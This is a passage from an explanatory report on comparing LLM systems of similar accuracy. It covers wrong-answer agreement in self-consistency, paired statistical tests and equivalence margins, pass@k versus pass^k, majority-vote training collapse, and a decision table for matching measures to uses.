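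A more accurate model can also make more repeated mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three small models on questions about financial reports, asking each question eight more times. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, at 69.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B the least, at 60.1%. But 19% of all Qwen's answers were unanimous and wrong, compared with 5% of Llama's. A company that had a person check answers only when the repeats disagreed would miss almost four times as many errors with Qwen as with Llama, although it would also have far fewer answers to check. On a second, easier set of financial questions, all three models gave unanimous wrong answers only 4% to 7% of the time.

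*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar difference between two models of nearly equal accuracy. The study uses 265,000 answers that graduate students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, the majority answer was correct for 52% of questions with GPT-4.1-mini and 48% with the full GPT-4.1. The full model was more consistent, with an average of 89% of samples giving the majority answer, compared with 82% for mini. But high agreement was a weaker sign of a correct answer for the full model. When at least 80% of samples agreed, its majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 36% for mini.

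Ding saw the same pattern in newer Claude models, though with only ten samples for each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7's answers agreed with each other more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6's did, but they were slightly less accurate. Opus's high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in GPQA's answer key.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested why wrong answers agree. They used some runs to estimate how likely a model was to give each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent runs with those probabilities. The simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers in five open models. On Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% of that agreement for GPQA and 59% to 78% for a set of competition mathematics problems.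 Differences between the students' runs could account for the rest. The simple formula with fixed probabilities therefore describes most of the agreement on wrong answers. On many questions, the model mostly repeats the same wrong answer when asked again.

### Conditions for trusting agreement

The formula and these experiments suggest three conditions under which agreement is good evidence of a correct answer.

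For agreement to signal a correct answer, the model should be well above chance on that type of question. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, asked two small models each GPQA question 64 times. Llama-3-8B was right 27% of the time on single runs, while random guessing would score 25%. On the questions where its answers agreed most, the majority answer was right 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where they agreed least. Qwen2.5-7B was right 34% of the time on single runs, and its majority answer was right 52.5% of the time where agreement was highest. Agreement was informative for Qwen, but a user who relied on its highest-agreement answers would still have accepted almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

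Wrong answers should also differ from one another, which is more likely when the answer can be any number than when there are only three wrong options. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers matched 26% of the time on AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers, and 77% of the time on four-option GPQA questions. Matching answers to open questions are therefore usually stronger evidence of correctness, unless a particular mistake is likely, such as forgetting to halve a result.

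Finally, the prompts should not push every run towards the same wrong answer. In multiple-choice tests, the order of the options can have this effect. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer by content in only 35% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 56%. Some of their agreement had come from a preference for certain positions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes two versions of Llama 3 8B that made the same mistake on a medical question. After shuffling, one changed its answer and the other repeated the mistake. The first was probably guessing, while the second behaved as if it had learned something false. A false statement in the prompt can also push runs towards the same wrong answer, and rewording the question won't help if every version includes that statement. Operadic consistency can expose some of these errors by changing how the model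 reaches the answer.

Asking a different model can also help if it doesn't share the bias. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error in Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Ding found much more overlap on GPQA. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer in 10 of 15 cases, about twice as often as their general tendencies to choose certain options would predict. The two results measure different things, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three wrong options.

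In the eye-chart study, agreement with the majority reading from all the chatbots had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy across eight combinations of chatbot and mode. Agreement signaled accuracy there because the majority was usually right. The correlation is slightly inflated because each chatbot's own readings counted toward the majority.

### Training for agreement

Developers can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate, most easily by lowering the temperature. Mehta ran 20 of the questions five times each at different temperatures. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.2 different action sequences per question at 0.7 and used one at 0, but its accuracy was 75% at both settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 1.7 sequences to one, and its accuracy stayed at 85%. A buyer who compared these settings by consistency would see a large improvement, even though the agents were right equally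 often.

Training can strengthen agreement on a wrong answer. When developers have no answer key, they sometimes sample several answers to each question and reward the model for giving the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continually rewarding a model's most likely answer drives the probability of that answer towards 1, even if it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Two of its answers will agree 52% of the time. Rewarding the most common answer moves the model towards always giving the wrong one, so agreement rises towards 100% and accuracy falls towards zero.

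If the right answer starts at 60% instead, the same training raises accuracy to 100%. Rewarding agreement can therefore help a model whose most common answers are mostly right. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that a model trained on majority votes peaked at roughly twice its original performance on new mathematics problems, but that longer training could make performance collapse. The researchers avoided this by testing the model on a small set of questions with known answers and stopping training at the peak.

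In *From the Inside Out* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the 2024 AIME contest, once with majority votes and once with the correct answers. With votes, the share of samples giving the majority answer rose much faster and soon reached its limit, but accuracy did not rise to match, so agreement alone would not have shown when to stop training.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested this kind of training on several small models. Only one of the off-the-shelf models made lasting gains, and it had already had extra training in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. The reward allows this collapse because a model that replied "0" to every question would always match its own majority answer. Rahman and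 colleagues also got Llama 3.2 3B to benefit from voting by first training it on worked solutions with the full reasoning.

Wrong votes may do less damage when their effects cancel out. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in the votes push the model in a common direction across whole batches of questions. If they don't, training on votes could work nearly as well as training on correct answers, even though many votes are wrong.

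## Choosing between two systems of similar accuracy

The company choosing between systems with 90% and 91% accuracy should first find out whether the gap is real. It should then choose a measure that fits how it will use the system, and compare the two systems on that measure.

### Checking the accuracy gap

The most sensitive method is a paired comparison, which gives both systems the same items and counts those where only one of them is right. Suppose that on 500 shared items, the first system alone is right on 35 (7%) and the second alone on 25 (5%), so the first is 2 points more accurate. If d₁ and d₂ are these two shares and n is the number of items, the standard error of the gap is

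√[(d₁ + d₂ − (d₁ − d₂)²) / n] = √[(0.12 − 0.0004) / 500] ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

The 95% margin is about twice that, so the gap is 2 points, give or take 3. The first system could be anywhere from 5 points better to 1 point worse.

*A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) describes McNemar's test, a standard check for right-or-wrong scores. If the systems were equally accurate, the 60 items on which they differ should split about evenly. The test statistic is (|35 − 25| − 1)² / 60 = 1.35, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in four.

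A larger test could settle the matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points, with the systems disagreeing equally often, the company would need

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1196 / 0.02², or about 2,300 items.

An unpaired comparison would need even more items. If the two accuracies are 90% and 88%, comparing only the averages on 500 items gives a margin of error of 3.9 points, instead of 3.0 with pairing, because it ignores that both systems tend to fail the same hard items.

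Buyers often have only the published averages, but they can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which is based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's accuracy, √[a(1 − a) / n], where a is the accuracy and n is the number of items. For a system with 90% accuracy on 100 items, that is 3 points, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points. The company's one-point gap is therefore almost no evidence of which system is more accurate.

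#### More items or more runs

Part of this uncertainty comes from the choice of test items and part from variation between runs. Mehta found that single-run tests ranked four agents in a different order 29.3% of the time. Averaging several runs of each item reduces the uncertainty from run variation, but not the uncertainty from the choice of items.

On MATH-500, Wang found that the choice of items typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of a gap as variation between runs. Item choice therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the variance. If its share were exactly a fifth in the 500-item example, averaging five runs per item would cut the margin from 3.0 points to 1.8. The company could then detect a 2-point gap with about 850 items instead of 2,300. But it would have to collect about 4,250 answers from each system instead of 2,300, so extra runs are a good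 substitute for extra items only when suitable items are scarce. The company can also use the extra runs to calculate consistency.

#### Margins that are too small

The simple formula can make a result look more certain than it is. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population. A company whose customers will ask new questions needs to know accuracy on the wider population, so its margin has to allow for the choice of benchmark questions.

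Related items also provide less information than the same number of independent items. If 500 questions concern only 50 documents, a system that misreads one document may fail ten questions, so the company should treat each document as a unit when it calculates the margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026) as finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. On that estimate, a reported margin of 3 points should be between 5 and 7.5 points.

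With a longer shortlist, some gaps will look significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, and each would have been significant at the usual 5% level if it had been the only comparison planned. A paired test might have confirmed some of them, but Chandrahas could not use one because the models' individual answers were not public. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to keep the pairing when comparing more than two models, by fitting one statistical model to all their scores on the shared questions.

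### Showing that two systems are equivalent

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two systems are equally accurate, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. Williams recommends choosing a region of practical equivalence, a range of accuracy gaps too small to matter, and then calculating the probability that the true gap lies inside it. If that probability is at least 95%, the tester can treat the systems as equivalent. If at least 95% of the probability lies on one side of the region, one system is better for practical purposes. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

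Suppose the company in the 500-item example doesn't care about gaps of up to 1 point in either direction. If its uncertainty about the true gap follows a normal distribution, there is a 74% chance that the first system is better by more than a point, a 23% chance that the two are equivalent, and a 3% chance that the second is better by more than a point, so the result is undecided.

Showing equivalence can take more items than finding a difference. Even if the two systems scored the same, the company would need about 4,600 items to show that they were within 1 point of each other. With 500 items, it could show only that they were within about 3 points.

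The width of the region should depend on how serious an error would be and how accurate the systems already are. Williams notes that a one-point improvement removes a fifth of the errors when the error rate is 5%, but matters much less when the rate is 25%. The company should set the region before it sees any results, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does with its equivalence bounds. Otherwise, it could widen the region until the systems looked the same.

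If a job requires five correct answers in a row, a buyer can compare the systems' pass^5 directly, without settling whether their accuracies are equal. The system with the higher pass^5 is better for that job, whether its advantage comes from higher accuracy or greater consistency.

### Matching the measure to the use

The three hypothetical models each average 80% accuracy on 100 items. Model A always solves the same 80, model B solves each item 80% of the time, and model C always solves the same 60 and solves each of the other 40 half the time.

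#### Single requests

Suppose each customer asks one question, once, and the questions are all unrelated. Every request then has an 80% chance of success with any of the three models, so the models have the same average number of errors and the same chance of an unusually bad day. Consistency gives no reason to prefer one. It becomes relevant when questions are repeated. If a tenth of customers asked the same question, Model A would answer all of them correctly or all of them incorrectly.

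This reasoning assumes that all errors cost the same. Suppose that out of 100 requests, the 90% system refuses eight and gives two wrong answers, while the 91% system gives nine wrong answers. If a refusal costs the company $5 in staff time and an unnoticed wrong answer costs $50, the first system's errors cost $140 and the second's cost $450. The company should then compare the average cost of errors per request instead of accuracy.

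#### Retries with a check

If a program or a person can reject wrong answers, the system can try again, and pass@k is the relevant measure. With a perfect check and at most five attempts per item, model A solves 80 of 100 items in 180 attempts, because it uses all five on each item it can't solve. Model B solves nearly all 100 in about 125 attempts.

Retries are riskier when the check is imperfect. If the check accepts one wrong answer in ten, about two of A's 20 wrong answers would get through after a single attempt. After up to five attempts, about eight would, because each retry is another chance for the check to accept a wrong answer. The buyer should therefore test the system and the check together, and count the wrong answers accepted as well as the items solved.

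#### Repeated tasks without a check

When a system does the same task repeatedly and nobody checks the results, pass^k is the right measure, and model A is the best of the three.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably one time in ten can still be useful if a programmer reviews its suggestions, but the same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds by itself. The choice between two equally accurate systems can therefore depend on how much of their work people will review.

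The case for consistency is less clear in workflows with several steps. Faghih and colleagues recommend Reliable@k, the version of pass^k that varies the wording, when outputs go straight into later components. But if a workflow has five unrelated steps, each as hard as a random item from the benchmark, all three models have the same chance of completing every step on one pass, 0.8⁵ or 32.8%.

The models differ when the company repeats the workflow. With model A, about a third of workflows succeed every time and the rest never do, while with model B every workflow succeeds about a third of the time. If the steps are very similar, such as reading five fields from the same form, A's successes tend to occur together, and its chance of completing the workflow in a single pass could approach 80%. The simplest solution is to treat the whole workflow as one item and run it several times.

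#### Majority voting

Majority voting can favour the less consistent model. If the company runs each item five times and accepts an answer given at least three times, model B is right with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 94.2%.

Model A stays at 80%, since all five of its votes are the same. Model C also stays at 80%, because if its wrong answers are identical, voting doesn't help on items it gets right only half the time. Real models will usually gain less than Model B does, because they often repeat the same mistakes. Five votes also cost five times as much as one answer.

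### Measuring consistency on the same items

To compare two systems on pass^5, the company can run every item five times on each system and count an item as passed only if all five answers are correct. The paired method then works as it did for accuracy. Suppose that, out of 500 items, only the first system passes on 12% and only the second passes on 6%. The gap is 6 points with a margin of error of 3.7, so it is unlikely to be chance. The test takes 5,000 answers across the two systems.

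Models that are nearly tied on accuracy often differ more in consistency, so a difference in consistency can be easier to detect with the same number of items. However, the 5,000 answers still come from only 500 items, and the margin of error has to account for that. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions to estimate uncertainty for the same reason, so that several wordings of a question don't count as independent evidence.

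The items should also come from the company's own work. NIST describes a set of logic problems and a set of table problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic problem, but their success varied more across the table problems than across the logic problems. A consistency score from one type of task may therefore be a poor guide to consistency on another, even when accuracy is the same.

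#### Settings and cost

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, says testers should always score systems the same way but need not always give them the same prompts. Identical prompts show how two systems respond to the same input, while prompts suited to each system show its best performance. Buyers should normally test each system with the prompt, temperature and reasoning setting they would actually use. Longer reasoning can reverse the ranking of two models, as it did for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in Kelly and colleagues' tests.

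A fair comparison also accounts for price. If model B costs a fifth as much as model A, the company can buy five votes from B for the price of one answer from A, and should compare B's 94% with A's 80%. If slower responses would drive customers away, the company has to account for that too.

#### Two models that call software tools

Faghih and colleagues provide a worked example with real models. Their version of BFCL, the software-tools benchmark, has 600 items, with a median of ten wordings each. Averaged over all wordings, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B have nearly the same success rate, but the two models differ on the measures for repeated attempts:

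| Measure | Better model | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under all five wordings (Reliable@5) | GPT-5.4-Mini | 9.6 points (5.5 to 14.0) |
| Correct under at least one of five wordings (Access@5) | Qwen-3 1.7B | 6.8 points (2.8 to 10.8) |

GPT-5.4-Mini is the better choice for an unattended system whose users phrase requests in different ways. If 100 requests each arrived in five wordings, it would handle about ten more of them correctly in all five than Qwen would. But if a program can recognise a failed call and reword the request, Qwen would solve about seven more of the 100 within five attempts.

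Qwen can solve more items than GPT-5.4-Mini, but it needs more attempts per item on average. An item with a success rate of p takes 1/p attempts on average to solve, and Faghih and colleagues averaged this over the items that each model could solve under at least one wording. GPT-5.4-Mini needed 1.50 attempts per solvable item and Qwen needed 1.92, which is 28% more. Qwen would therefore be cheaper per solved item if each call cost less than 78% of a call to GPT-5.4-Mini.

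That comparison is rough, because each average covers a different set of items. Qwen's average includes some items that GPT-5.4-Mini never solved, and these probably take many attempts. The figures also leave out the calls each model would waste on items it can't solve. A company could measure the full cost by setting a limit on retries and dividing total spending by the number of solved items.

This pair is also an unusually clear case, since most near-tied pairs in the study differed much less.

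### Objections to choosing by consistency

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that agents with similar success rates could differ sharply in how consistently they behaved. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives some support to the objection that consistency mostly repeats what accuracy already shows. It found that more accurate agents were also more consistent in a small sample on CORE-Bench, a benchmark where accuracy has become too high to separate the best agents.

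The objection is strong when a buyer compares a good system with a poor one, but weaker when the two are nearly tied. The overlap between accuracy and consistency doesn't matter if the buyer decides on pass^k alone. It is a problem when someone treats the two as independent reasons to prefer the same system. Scores that need no answer key, such as answer agreement and operadic consistency, are a poor substitute for pass^k because a system can also score well on them by repeating the same mistakes.

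#### The cost of extra runs

Five runs per item cost five times as much as one, and for single requests the money would be better spent on more items. But for repeated tasks, a single run can't show whether the model would succeed again. One compromise is to run all the items once and then repeat a random sample. The sample should include items that both systems got right. If the company repeats only the failures, it will find out which failures were due to chance but not which successes were, and both systems will look better than they are.

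#### Picking a favourable measure

A tester with several measures can choose whichever one favours the system they already prefer. If a tester makes five independent comparisons between two equal systems, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Williams describes a simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

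Even after the correction, two real results can support opposite choices, because at equal accuracy a system that is ahead on pass^2 is always behind on pass@2. A company can protect itself by writing down the intended use, the measure, the number of attempts and the smallest gap it cares about before anyone sees the results. Sellers also have an incentive to pick a favourable measure, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. The company should therefore keep some of its own test items private.

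#### Constant and scattered failures

Failures that always occur on the same items are easier to find. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that developers can make targeted fixes when an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, whereas unpredictable failures rule out reliable deployment. All 20 of model A's failures show up in a single run of the benchmark. If the company can recognise such requests in advance and send them to its staff, A will handle the remaining 80% without a mistake.

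The company can also split the work between model B and its staff by running each request through B twice and sending it to staff when the answers disagree. B is right both times on 64% of requests and wrong both times on 4%. If the two wrong answers always match, the company automates 68% of requests, and about 6% of the automated answers are wrong. That is worse than A with perfect routing, but much better than B alone. Princeton University's claim that scattered failures rule out reliable deployment is therefore too strong, since votes, retries and disagreement checks can all catch them. These methods can't correct A's failures, because A would give the same wrong answer each time.

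A's advantage depends on whether its failures follow a visible pattern. If it fails every question about tax, the company can send tax questions to an accountant. If there is no visible pattern, a list of 20 failed test items won't help staff predict which new requests will go wrong. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency* found a related problem in some agents, which behave in much the same way each time they repeat a task but very differently from one task to another. To check for a pattern, the company should sort A's failures into types and test A on new items of each type.

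### Whether consistency predicts performance in use

No published study seems to have tested whether buyers who choose the more consistent of two equally accurate systems get better results in practice, though some have examined parts of the question. The case for choosing the more consistent system rests on mathematics and benchmark results.

Mehta ranked four models by how consistently they behaved on question answering, and found the same order on 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench. This suggests that consistency may carry over between types of work. But two unrelated rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, and Mehta measured how consistently the models behaved, not how often they repeated correct answers. Ranking the models by accuracy also gave similar orders on both tests, so accuracy may have been just as good a guide.

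*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) proposes judging a ranking of agents by how well it predicts their ranking on tasks outside the original test. The paper argues that rankings based on average scores often don't hold on such tasks, but it only outlines a pilot study of its proposed approach. That study could include consistency as a predictor.

According to *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a company would need records of many past changes to its system before it could rely on test scores alone. Each record would show the change in the test score and the change in a live result, such as how many customers got their problem solved. If gains on the test had usually come with live gains, the company could approve a new change when the estimated risk of harm was low enough. Otherwise, it would run a live trial.

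Schultzberg tried this on 183 news headline experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive. The link between test scores and live results was so weak that the method sent every change to a live trial. Headlines are very different from the tasks in this comparison, and the test scores did not measure repeated correctness, so the result mainly shows that even a precise test score can predict live results poorly.

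Noise can also hide a real link between gains on a test and gains in live use. In one of Schultzberg's invented examples, true test gains explain 60% of the variation in true live gains, but measurement error reduces the observed figure to 24%. The example assumes 200 past changes. A company that has switched models only a few times can't estimate this link, so a live trial is its best option.

The software around a model can have a larger effect than the model itself. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that preventing ignored code suggestions from reappearing, with the model unchanged, reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4%. Later, a new model and changes to the editor together reduced them by 10.1%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Changes like these could easily hide a small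 difference in consistency between two models. The paper also reports that offline benchmarks don't perfectly predict live results.

If the two systems are nearly tied, the company can send each new request at random to one of them and compare the outcomes. It would need about 3,800 requests per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 88%. If it can send every request to both systems and grade both answers while showing customers only one, it can use the paired method, which needs fewer requests. Either trial should include repeated requests if the company intends to rely on repeated success.

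### Decision table

The last column applies each rule to the three invented models with 80% accuracy.

| Intended use | What to compare | Best of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests, each asked once, with equally costly errors | Accuracy | No difference |
| Errors with very different costs | Average cost of errors | Depends on which errors each makes |
| A dependable check and up to five attempts | pass@5 and cost per solved item | B (99.97% solved) |
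| Majority vote of five answers | Accuracy after voting | B (94%) |
| The same task five times without a check | pass^5 | A (80%) |
| Staff handle the types of request that the system fails | Accuracy on the remaining requests | A, if staff can recognise those types in advance |
| No clear difference on the relevant measure | Price, speed or results of a live trial | Whichever is cheaper or does better in the trial |
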